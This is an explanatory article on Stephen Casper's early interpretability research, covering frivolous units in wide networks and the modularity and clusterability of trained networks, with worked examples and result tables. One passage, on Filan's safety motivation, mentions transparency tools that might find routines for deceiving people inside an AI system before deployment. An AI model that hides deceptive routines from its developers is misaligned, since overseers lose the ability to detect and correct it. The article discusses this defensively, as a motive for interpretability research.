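# Stephen Casper's early research on frivolous units and modularity in neural networks

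## What did Stephen Casper study before his PhD, and why?

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. He did his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He wrote his first papers as a Harvard undergraduate and early in his PhD. They are about neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network learns a task from examples, without anyone writing rules for it, so the people who train it can measure how often it is right and still not know how it reaches its answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out.

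In Boston, Casper worked with a team of neuroscientists and computer scientists to study what the extra neurons in an oversized network do. He also worked with researchers at Berkeley to study whether a network's neurons form groups that a person could examine one at a time.

### The papers and the people

Casper was in Harvard's class of 2021. Abugov and Shang (2020), in *Stephen M. Casper*, a profile for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, described him as a statistics student who mostly wrote code and did math, and who had been writing deep learning papers for a few years. His senior thesis dealt with a threat to reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, rather than with frivolous units or modularity. He also planned to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, so he had a safety motive by the end of 2020, though the profile doesn't link it to his papers on the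 inside of networks.

Casper began this research in Boston, as an undergraduate in the group of Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Boston Children's Hospital and at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which brings together research on natural and artificial intelligence. *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (December 2019) describes two kinds of neuron, or "unit", that become more numerous as a network gets wider. Casper shared first authorship with Xavier Boix, who worked at the hospital and at MIT. The other authors were Vanessa D'Amario, Ling Guo, Kasper Vinken and Kreiman.

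Martin Schrimpf had joined Casper, Boix and their colleagues by the time the final version, *Frivolous Units*, appeared in the May 2021 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI. *Frivolous Units* renamed both kinds of unit. "Removable" units, which a network can lose with little change to its output, became "prunable" units. "Repeated" units became "redundant" units, and their definition also changed. In 2019 a unit counted as repeated when its activity closely tracked that of another unit. In the 2021 version, a unit counted as redundant if some weighted sum of other units' activities reproduced its own. A unit whose activity always equals the sum of two others' activities is therefore redundant, even if it doesn't closely resemble either of them.

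Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a first paper on modularity in pruned networks in March 2020. Casper was not an author. He worked with Filan as an intern, as Filan recalled years later when he interviewed Casper for a podcast. *Importance and Coherence*, named after two measures of what a group of neurons contributes, followed in January 2021. In March, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 2020 paper with a larger study. Filan, Casper and Hod were its primary authors, with Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. CHAI announced it as the work of "researchers and former interns", so Casper's internship was over by then.

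Casper listed Harvard as his affiliation on that paper. By October 2021, when the group posted *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, he was at MIT's computer science laboratory. In February 2022, the group retitled the paper *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). The paper lists Hod, Filan and Casper as equal contributors.

This last paper overlaps with the start of Casper's PhD. It relies on importance and coherence, the measures in the January 2021 title, which the group already had before he left Harvard, but it appeared when he was a doctoral student under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The frivolous-units and clusterability papers date from his undergraduate years. In 2022, during his PhD, Casper was the first-listed author of *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper with Hod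 and colleagues that combined the two strands of the Berkeley work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has to tell pears from apples using two numbers, a fruit's girth and its height. Three neurons, A, B and C, each multiply the girth and height by fixed numbers and add the results, counting a negative total as zero. A final neuron multiplies the three totals by other fixed numbers and adds the results to get a score. The network classifies the fruit as a pear if the score is above zero and as an apple otherwise.

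| Neuron | What it computes | Multiplier in the score | Tall fruit (girth 1, height 2) | Squat fruit (girth 2, height 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | height − girth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 × girth − height | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | girth + height | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | | 5 (pear) | −3 (apple) |

The multipliers are the network's *weights*. This network has nine, two for each of A, B and C and three in the score. The number a neuron passes on, such as B's 3 for the squat fruit, is its *activation*. A, B and C form a *layer*. The *width* of a network is the number of units in each of its layers, here three. Adding layers makes a network deeper.

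*Ablation* means removing units to see what changes. Removing B raises the squat fruit's score from −3 to 3, which changes its label to pear. Removing A or C alone changes neither fruit's label, but removing both lowers the tall fruit's score to 0, which changes its label to apple. Even in this tiny network, testing units one at a time gives the wrong idea of how many could be removed without changing a label.

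Networks for images usually slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture, which produces a map with one activation for each position. This map is called a *channel*, and both of Casper's groups treated each channel as one unit.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the answers on a set of examples improve. A network is *overparameterized* when it has more weights than the task needs, which in practice often means far more weights than training examples. One kind of network in the clusterability study, which reads handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, has four layers of 256 units. It has about 400,000 weights, and the standard training set has 60,000 images. Doubling the width of two neighboring layers from 256 to 512 units quadruples the number of weights between them, from 65,536 to 262,144. Casper and colleagues noted in 2019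 that networks on this scale are large enough to memorize an entire dataset, even one with random labels.

*Regularization* means discouraging needless complexity during training. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 12 in the fruit network. L2 regularization uses the sum of their squares, which is 18. L1 tends to reduce small weights to zero, while L2 mostly shrinks large ones. Dropout instead switches off a random selection of units at each training step (about half in the digit networks of Filan and colleagues), so that the answer cannot depend on any single unit.

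*Weight pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero during training. Filan and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the weights, which leaves the digit network with about 40,000. Most units remain, but with fewer connections. The Boston work uses "prunable" differently, to describe a unit that can be removed entirely, along with all its connections, with little effect on the output.

### Why study single units, and why look for parts

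When Filan asked Casper on the podcast why he worked on interpretability, Casper called part of the answer "kind of boring": many people were interested in it, and he already had experience with it. He added that it has a place in most plans for making AI very safe. He and his co-authors gave more specific reasons in their papers, and those reasons differ between the Boston and Berkeley work.

The research in Boston began with a puzzle. When a network is made wider, its accuracy on new examples stays level or rises, even though it can represent everything a narrower network can and more, which should give it more room to go wrong. Earlier work had often approached this through properties of the network's weights taken together, such as the size of its weight matrices. Casper and colleagues wanted to know what happens in individual units. The 2019 introduction gives only this argument. In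 the AAAI version, they added that biologically inspired research studies units one by one, which offers "a more granular interpretation of the neural mechanisms".

The approach suited Kreiman's group. Neuroscientists record from single cells and infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Researchers can do the same experiments under far better conditions in a neural network, where they can read every activation and reverse every lesion. The comparison with brains cannot show whether the single unit is the right thing to study. The group's later definition of redundancy gives some reason to doubt that it is, because researchers can tell that a unit is redundant only by comparing it with the rest of the layer.

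At Berkeley, the reason for studying modularity was transparency. Filan and colleagues argued that if a system consists of separable parts, people can understand the whole by inspecting what each part does and combining the results. They chose weight pruning because pressure to keep connections few is a plausible cause of modularity in living things. Hod and colleagues added that groups of neurons would give interpretability researchers another level of description, beyond the single neurons that many existing methods focus on.

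Filan explained the safety reasoning behind this most fully in a blog post, which Berkeley's CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). Filan used "mechanistic transparency" to mean tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an outline of its algorithm that a developer can read without running the system. The outline may use large building blocks such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each block breaks down into smaller ones. Ideally, the breakdown ends with a piece of the network small enough for a person to work out its behavior with pen and paper within an hour.

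Filan set two main conditions for the outline. It has to be faithful, meaning that replacing each block with its contents, all the way down, gives back the original network or something very close to it. The blocks also have to be understandable. Splitting a 256-layer image classifier into its first and last 128 layers would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. A useful outline would show edge detectors feeding into detectors for floppy ears, and those feeding into the network's classification of the picture. Filan has since acknowledged that conversations with Chris Olah, a pioneer of this style of interpretability, and Olah's early experiments probably influenced the post.

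With such tools, developers could search a system for routines for deceiving people, without first letting it act in a test environment that might leak. Filan again addressed this in a later essay, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*. He wanted the check to happen before deployment, because otherwise a system might behave badly before anyone detected the problem. He also wanted the method to be a trusted algorithm rather than another learned system. The Berkeley group's basic method fits this second preference fairly well, because it sorts neurons into groups by a fixed procedure. Hod and colleagues pointed out that the version that uses only the weights doesn't require data or running the network.

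The computer engineer Wei Dai was not convinced by the plan. He guessed that a human-level system trained only for ability would be spaghetti code, with so many modules and interactions that no team could follow it. Training for both ability and understandability might be much harder, perhaps impossible. Filan replied that he hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that training could reward and that would also make the system understandable. In 2021 he, Casper and their colleagues tried one candidate by training small networks to divide more cleanly into groups. Whether a cleaner division makes a network easier to understand is a separate question, which another reader of the 2018 post had already raised. This reader wrote that mathematics might guide the search for a good way to take a network apart, but that showing that the pieces mean something to people could be just as hard or harder.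 Filan answered that smaller functions would probably be easier to interpret, which was a reasonable guess but had no experiment to support it. The Berkeley papers also treat these questions separately, with *Clusterability* covering how well networks divide into groups and *Quantifying Local Specialization* covering whether the groups do anything recognizable.

Filan also expected research on compressing networks to help, which connects the Berkeley project to the Boston one. If many units in a wide network are frivolous, the Boston group's word for units that are prunable or redundant, then someone who studies the network unit by unit will spend much of their time on units it doesn't need. They may also miss any sub-task that depends on many units at once. Whole layers are too coarse, as Filan's example of the 256-layer classifier shows. Between the single unit and the layer there are an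 enormous number of possible groupings, and both projects bear on which of them people should use to understand a network.

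## Why does making a network wider not make it less accurate?

When Casper and colleagues trained several common image networks at a range of widths, the wider versions were at least as accurate on new images as the narrower ones. This was despite the risk of overfitting, in which a wide network uses its extra capacity to memorize every training image and does poorly on others. Overfitting is the usual reason to keep a model small.

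Frankle and Carbin had already offered part of an explanation in 2019 with the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a few of a large network's connections happen to start with random weights well suited to the task, and that these connections are crucial to the network's performance after training. A wide network is more likely to contain such a set, just as a person with more tickets is more likely to win. This helps explain why wide networks do well, but not why the other connections do no damage, even though they still feed into the output and a wide network has more of them.

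Casper and colleagues answered that many of the extra units are frivolous. The wide network computes nearly the same function as a narrower one would, so its spare capacity is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

### Prunable and redundant units

Removing a network's prunable units changes its output little. A redundant unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. Removing it may change the output, but adjusting the remaining weights can correct this. For example, if unit C always equals A plus B and the next layer multiplies C by 4, removing C and adding 4 to the weights on both A and B preserves the output.

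People who compress networks usually check that the smaller network is as accurate as the original. Casper and colleagues wanted the smaller network to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This test is stricter because two networks can each be right on 90 of 100 images but disagree on 20, if they have no errors in common.

Three constructions in the paper show that prunability and redundancy can occur together or separately. For example, a narrow network might have two units in its last hidden layer, with activities 2 and 3 for some input. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Each row of the table shows a way to double this layer's width without changing the output.

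| What the extra units are | Activities | Output weights | Output | Output without the last two units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prunable and redundant | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only prunable | 2, 3, 7, 4 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only redundant | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 50.5, 49.5, −49.5, −50.5 | −1 | 249.5 |

In the "only prunable" row, the new units respond to something unrelated to what the old units respond to. A single input can't show this, so the 7 and 4 stand for activities that are uncorrelated with the others across the whole dataset. The new units don't affect the network's output because their output weights are zero.

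The weights in the last row come from adding a large number, here 100, to the original weights for one copy, subtracting it for the other copy, and halving the results. The large weights cancel as long as all four units are present, but removing only the first unit changes the output from −1 to −102. Adding up the weights of each duplicated pair gives 50.5 − 49.5 = 1 and 49.5 − 50.5 = −1, the weights of the original network, so two units are still enough to compute the same output.

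### How the group counted them

Casper and colleagues measured prunability as the number of randomly chosen units they could remove from throughout a network before 20% of its labels for test images changed. Finding the largest removable set would take far too long, so they tried three random selections and kept the highest score. The 20% limit is a loose test of whether two functions match, since a network that was right on 90% of images could fall to 70% and still pass. The trends were similar at other limits, up to 50%.

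To measure redundancy, they recorded each layer's activities across the test images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activities vary most. They counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance and subtracted that count from the number of units in the layer. For example, if 60 directions are needed in a layer of 100 units, the layer has 40 redundant units.

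Casper and his coauthors varied the networks' width from a quarter of the standard size to four times it. They trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection, and AlexNet and ResNet56 to classify the smaller images in CIFAR-10. They also trained simple networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data. Their hardware could not handle Inception-v3 with every layer wider than standard, so they widened only one of its layers beyond that size.

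Casper and colleagues summarized the results as a gain, g, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. Suppose 40 of a network's 100 units are prunable. If the network doubles to 200 units with g = 3, then 120 are prunable, and their share rises from 40% to 60%. The number of other units still grows, from 60 to 80. With g = 2, the shares would stay the same. The researchers argued that g = 2 is expected in an untrained network, where random weights give every unit the same expected influence, so removing a tenth of the units does equal damage at any width.

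### What happened as the networks grew

In trained networks, the smallest gains were above 2 in all cases except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. On ImageNet, the growth was mainly in prunable units, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate as the network.

The size of the random starting weights affected which kind of unit appeared. AlexNets that differed only in this respect gained either more prunable units or more redundant ones, and kept their accuracy in both cases. This is a good reason to measure both kinds, because a study of prunability alone would have missed much of the spare capacity in some networks.

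Explicit regularization had only modest effects, even when Casper and colleagues combined dropout, L2 regularization (also known as weight decay) and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They therefore attributed the growth of frivolous units to implicit regularization, the tendency of training to find simple solutions even without explicit regularization.

Casper and his coauthors also trained AlexNets and ResNet56s on images with random labels, which a network can only memorize. Networks of standard width or wider fitted at least 99% of these labels, and the number of frivolous units still grew with width, with gains above 2 for redundant units. A network can therefore have many frivolous units without having learned anything useful about new images. At most, frivolous units explain why extra width does little harm to the solution a network has found, but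 not why that solution is good.

If wide networks have many units they don't need, their units might also be harder to understand. The group tested this with feature visualization, which produces an image that activates a given unit as strongly as possible. They compared eight units from a narrow network with eight from a wide one at 16 places in ResNet18 and Inception-v3. They measured each image's total variation, the amount of difference between neighboring pixels, and took smoother images to be more interpretable. The narrow network's images were clearly smoother at five of the 16 places and the wide network's at two. When they compared the images' frequency components instead, each network's images were clearly smoother at two places. Eight units is a small sample and smoothness is a crude measure of what a person can understand, so the test could have missed a real difference.

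### Are wide networks really "not that wide"?

The title *Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide* overstates the paper's results. The number of non-frivolous units grew with width in every network, though more slowly than the width did. Even when the gain is high, most of the added units can be useful. For example, if 10 of 100 units are prunable and the gain is 3, doubling the width adds 20 prunable units and 80 others.

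However, a wide network can match a narrow one without any frivolous units. The paper's appendix describes data in which the first entry of each example records whether the number of ones among the remaining entries is odd or even. A narrow network can read the answer from the first entry with one unit. A wider network could ignore that entry and work out the answer from the others, using a separate unit for each possible pattern (1,024 patterns if there are ten other entries). It would give the same answers and need all of its units. So the group learned something about training when they found that frivolous units multiply as networks get wider.

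Two problems with the measurements limit how much Casper and colleagues could learn from them. The first concerns convolutional networks. For redundancy, they counted each channel as one unit, but for prunability they counted every position in every channel separately. Random removal therefore takes out scattered positions and rarely a whole channel. A narrower network would have fewer whole channels, so high prunability is only indirect evidence that a narrower network would suffice. Because the two measures count different things as units, nobody can add their counts to get a total share of frivolous units.

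The other problem is that the baseline for redundancy comes from an argument that random weights leave the units uncorrelated, which can't be quite right when many units receive the same few inputs. The smaller synthetic dataset has 10 inputs, so if units only added up weighted inputs, no more than 10 of them could be linearly independent, however wide the layer. Going from 32 to 64 units would then increase the number of redundant units from 22 to 54, a factor of about 2.5, without any training. Real units also turn negative totals into zero, which allows more than 10 to be independent. Even so, some of the measured gain in redundancy may come from the limited variety of the data, in which case implicit regularization would explain less of it.

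### What produces the extra units

Casper and colleagues left the cause to future work. One possible cause is the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which bases each step on a small random batch of examples. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can drive units into states that further training can't get them out of. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, they stay at zero, and the unit is prunable. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates and remain identical, so either one is redundant.

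Noise pulls weights toward these states because the random steps shrink in proportion to the distance left, and steps like that tend to reduce the distance. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $100, wins half of their money and then loses half goes up to $150 and then down to $75. The data may pull the weights the other way, and the outcome depends on which force is stronger. With enough noise, units can collapse even when this worsens the network's fit to its training data.

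In image networks, Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical units. In one network, the share of independent units was much smaller where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, as this account would predict for excess width. Larger learning rates, which make training steps bigger, usually left fewer independent units.

Casper and colleagues had found no discernible effect of learning rate or batch size, but they multiplied both by the same factor. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. That ratio never changed in the Boston experiment, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. The theory is incomplete, though, since changing the batch size alone had complicated effects in Chen and colleagues' own networks.

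Chen and colleagues also linked simpler networks to better accuracy, which the random-label experiment could not do. Networks that trained for longer at a high learning rate before switching to a lower one had fewer independent units and were more accurate on new images. In a simplified linear network, they showed that this happens because noise keeps the network from learning weak patterns, which are more likely to be accidents of the training data. But their account covers only part of what the Boston group measured, because they counted only units with very small weights and near-copies of other units. A unit can also be prunable because later layers ignore it, or redundant because it equals a sum of several others.

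Weight decay may also produce near-copies, given enough time. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes "condensation", the tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs, which depends on the training settings. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) tracks condensation in a network with 200 hidden neurons. The loss, a measure of the network's error, reached a minimum after 447 passes through the data, but the neurons formed tight groups only much later in the 80,000-pass run. Casper and colleagues stopped training their AlexNets at peak validation accuracy, which was probably too early for such a slow process. This might be one reason weight decay mattered so little in their results.

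### What width does in larger models

The Boston group inferred that a narrower network could do the same job. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different widths directly in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, adjusting the training so that networks learn features at a similar pace at any width. Beyond a certain width, the networks agreed even in their answers to individual test examples. A width of 128 channels was enough for an easy image task, about 512 channels for ImageNet, and a width of about 4,000 for a language task.

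The theory that Casper and his colleagues were testing suggests that a unit can be prunable and still do the same sort of work as its neighbors. It treats the units of a very wide layer as independent draws from one distribution, like the people in an opinion poll. Leaving half of the people out of a large poll barely changes the result, even though each of them gave a valid answer.

Vyas and colleagues also found limits to the agreement between narrow and wide networks. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on, and averaging several narrow networks did not match one wide network. When networks went through the same data many times, wider ones didn't always do better, so the finding that width does no harm has exceptions.

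Widening a language model also seems to add more spare capacity than useful capacity. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small models with eight different widths in their feed-forward layers, which hold most of a language model's neurons. Like Casper and colleagues, they analyzed the directions in which the neurons' activities vary. Their fits imply that doubling the width multiplied the number of dominant directions by only about 1.3 to 1.5, and multiplied a measure that gives more weight to weak directions by about 1.8 to 2.1. The fits for dominant directions were loose, and a direction with little variance can still matter to the output.

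Among much larger models, bigger ones use more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one group of a model's neurons and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models using that 2.9% as the limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found that larger models generally tolerate a larger share of zeroed activations. These neurons are not frivolous in Casper's sense, because all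 three studies chose which ones to silence afresh for each input, and a neuron that does nothing for one word may be essential for the next.

Spare capacity can also be useful during training and unnecessary afterwards. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026), pruned vision models that started with 3 and 7 billion parameters offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than unpruned models with 2 and 5 billion. This fits the lottery ticket hypothesis well. Size made less difference in models that process text, where the model family mattered more.

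Research on superposition suggests that language models may be too narrow. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in a toy model with strong superposition, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, because features interfere less when they have more dimensions to share. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that open language models come close to this, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1, but cautions that the match doesn't establish what causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

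The amount of spare width probably depends on the task. Casper and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers, which have far less to learn than language models. Vyas and colleagues needed a width of 128 for an easy image task but about 4,000 for text.

### Is the single unit worth counting?

If unrelated features share neurons, a neuron count may not measure anything useful about a network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this worry is mostly mistaken. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in one language model have one main job. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, agree that neurons are good units of analysis but found that some have several unrelated meanings. inneratom-ai disputes how few neurons a model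 needs at once and has not yet tested the 90% figure.

Cammarata also trained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions separate neurons responded to specific kinds. Some of the extra units in the Boston networks may have specialized in a similar way. Removing a neuron that responds to one kind of car would change the labels of few images, so the neuron would look prunable even though a person could easily say what it does.

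Ablation can undervalue neurons in language models too, because a neuron that a network could easily lose may still be worth interpreting. Working with Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

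## Do trained networks divide into groups of strongly connected neurons?

Filan and colleagues found that trained networks often divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than expected by chance. But in most of the networks, more than half of the connection weight on a group's neurons leads to other groups.

The first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), covered only multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer. It divided each network into four groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* used 12 groups and added convolutional networks, including some large ones that other researchers had trained.

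### From a network to a graph

Filan and colleagues represented an MLP as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron was a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each line's strength was the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so weights of −3 and 3 counted the same. They dropped any neuron that weight pruning had left with no connections. They also left out biases, the constants that neurons add to their totals, even though a bias can determine whether a neuron is ever active.

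In a convolutional network, each point is a channel of a convolutional layer. A separate small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the strength of the line between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in their grid.

The group scored each division of a graph by its normalized cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to Xₖ, the formula is:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

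W(X₁, rest) is the total strength of the lines between group X₁ and the rest of the network. The volume, vol(X₁), is the sum of the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in the group, so a line between two members counts twice. Dividing by the volume discourages lopsided splits, such as separating a single weakly connected neuron from the rest.

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 connect to hidden neurons 3 and 4. The connections 1–3 and 2–4 each have a weight of 4, and 1–4 and 2–3 each have a weight of 1. The natural groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The connections between the groups have a total weight of 2, and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, which here is 20%.

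### How the algorithm chooses the groups

A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all for the lowest n-cut. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one. It first gives each neuron a number, with similar numbers for strongly connected neurons. In the example, neurons 1 and 3 get +1, and neurons 2 and 4 get −1.

These numbers come from a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). A is the table of line strengths, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total line strength. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change least between strongly connected neurons. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector can give every neuron the same number, which doesn't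 help divide them into groups. In the example, the next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector is the list of +1s and −1s.

To find 12 groups, the algorithm takes the first 12 eigenvectors, which give each neuron 12 coordinates. A standard method called k-means then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

### The comparison with shuffled copies

Some weights are always larger than others, so even a random network can be divided where its connections are weak. To account for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each network (100 for the ImageNet models), shuffled the weights within each layer so that they joined different neurons, and clustered every copy again.

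If shuffling gives both 4s in the example to neuron 1, the best division has an n-cut of 5/13 + 5/7, or about 1.10, so the original arrangement is much more clusterable. But two of the six possible arrangements of these weights score 0.4, so a network this small could easily match the original by chance, and the test only becomes informative with many more connections.

A network has high *absolute clusterability* if its n-cut is low, and high *relative clusterability* if its n-cut is low compared with those of the shuffled copies. Relative clusterability is better evidence that training has arranged the weights into groups.

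### Which networks passed

The table gives average n-cuts for some of the networks. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and VGG is a family of deep convolutional networks. The last two columns show the n-cut divided by 12, as a percentage.

| Network | N-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Weight leaving a group | Same, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
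| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| Same, with L1 instead of dropout | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% | 84% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 68% | 30% |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

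The results were most consistent for MLPs trained with dropout or with no regularization. Whether trained on digits or pictures of clothing, each of these networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, before and after pruning.

With L1 regularization, the shuffled copies were far more clusterable than the trained networks. L1 leaves few large weights, and shuffling them probably breaks the graph into fragments that the algorithm can separate by cutting very little weight. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained with L2. The n-cut was occasionally close to zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest, so a very low n-cut doesn't necessarily mean that a network divides into 12 substantial parts. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which was reasonable but makes the L2 results harder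 to interpret.

Convolutional networks did much worse. After pruning, none of the 40 small ones beat all of its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also trained five VGGs on CIFAR-10 in each of ten ways. In eight of the ten, at most one network beat all its copies. The other two ways combined pruning with dropout.

The six ImageNet networks did better, each beating at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. But the researchers had only one trained version of each network, so they couldn't check whether another training run would give the same result.

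The result also depends on the number of groups. Pruned MLPs passed almost as reliably with four, seven or ten groups as with 12, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks beat all its shuffled copies. The average n-cut for digits without dropout was 0.333, against 0.330 for the copies. This is probably because the best way to cut a network in two is between its early and late layers. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so this cut has the same n-cut in every copy.

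### How separate are the groups?

A network can pass the shuffle test and still be hard to divide into separate groups. ResNet-50's n-cut was 0.06 below the average of its shuffled copies, a reduction of less than 2%. That difference amounts to dozens of standard deviations because the copies hardly differed from one another. The test shows whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, and with enough connections even a tiny difference will pass.

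In the MLPs with dropout, about 70% of a group's connection weight was on connections to neurons outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 86% before training. Assigning neurons to 12 equal groups at random would give about 92%. Training therefore made the groups more separate, but someone who studied one group in isolation would still ignore most of its neurons' connection weight.

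The lowest n-cuts are weak evidence about the effects of training. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, asked whether bigger networks score well just because they offer more chances to find a good cut. This is mostly true of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose shuffled copies scored almost as low. Inception-v3's design includes parallel branches, which shuffling within layers preserves. Depth also lowers the n-cut, because the algorithm can put different layers in different groups. Even before training, the VGGs had n-cuts of about 8.5, while the shallower MLPs had n-cuts above 10. Ranking different designs by n-cut alone therefore makes little sense.

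Shah also asked what would happen with hundreds or thousands of groups. Filan and colleagues tried no more than 12, so the groups in a big network would be very large. A 12-way division could miss a small, well-separated circuit, so weak clusterability at this scale doesn't rule out modularity at a finer scale.

### Does pruning explain the result?

In the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a contributor named Zach praised the experiments but was less enthusiastic about the results for pruned networks. Pruning isn't common practice, and Zach thought it could almost be defined in terms of clusterability. If removing connections is much the same as creating groups, finding groups in pruned networks is unsurprising.

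One of the paper's authors replied that some graphs, called expanders, have very few connections but are still hard to divide. The author conceded that the known examples lack the layered structure of a neural network, but added that the pruned networks were also more clusterable than shuffled copies with equally few connections.

The paper contains further evidence for the second point, which is the stronger one. Filan and colleagues also made copies in which they shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, so that the same pairs of neurons stayed connected. The trained networks were more clusterable than these copies, so the strengths of the surviving connections contribute to the grouping. The partly shuffled copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, which means that the choice of which connections to remove also contributes. MLPs passed the shuffle test before any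 pruning, though by a small margin (10.02 against 10.17 for digits without regularization).

Experiments with random noise separate the effect of pruning from the effect of learning. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts were about 10.3, about the same as in untrained networks. Pruning made the networks more clusterable in absolute terms, lowering the n-cuts to 9.34, but not relative to their shuffled copies, which averaged 9.33. None of the ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

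With only 3,000 noise images, the networks trained without dropout memorized every label. All ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15 for the copies. Extra training can't explain this, because these networks processed a quarter as many images in total, and 1,000 passes through the larger set had no such effect. Dropout interfered with memorization, and only six of the ten networks trained with it passed the comparison with their shuffled copies.

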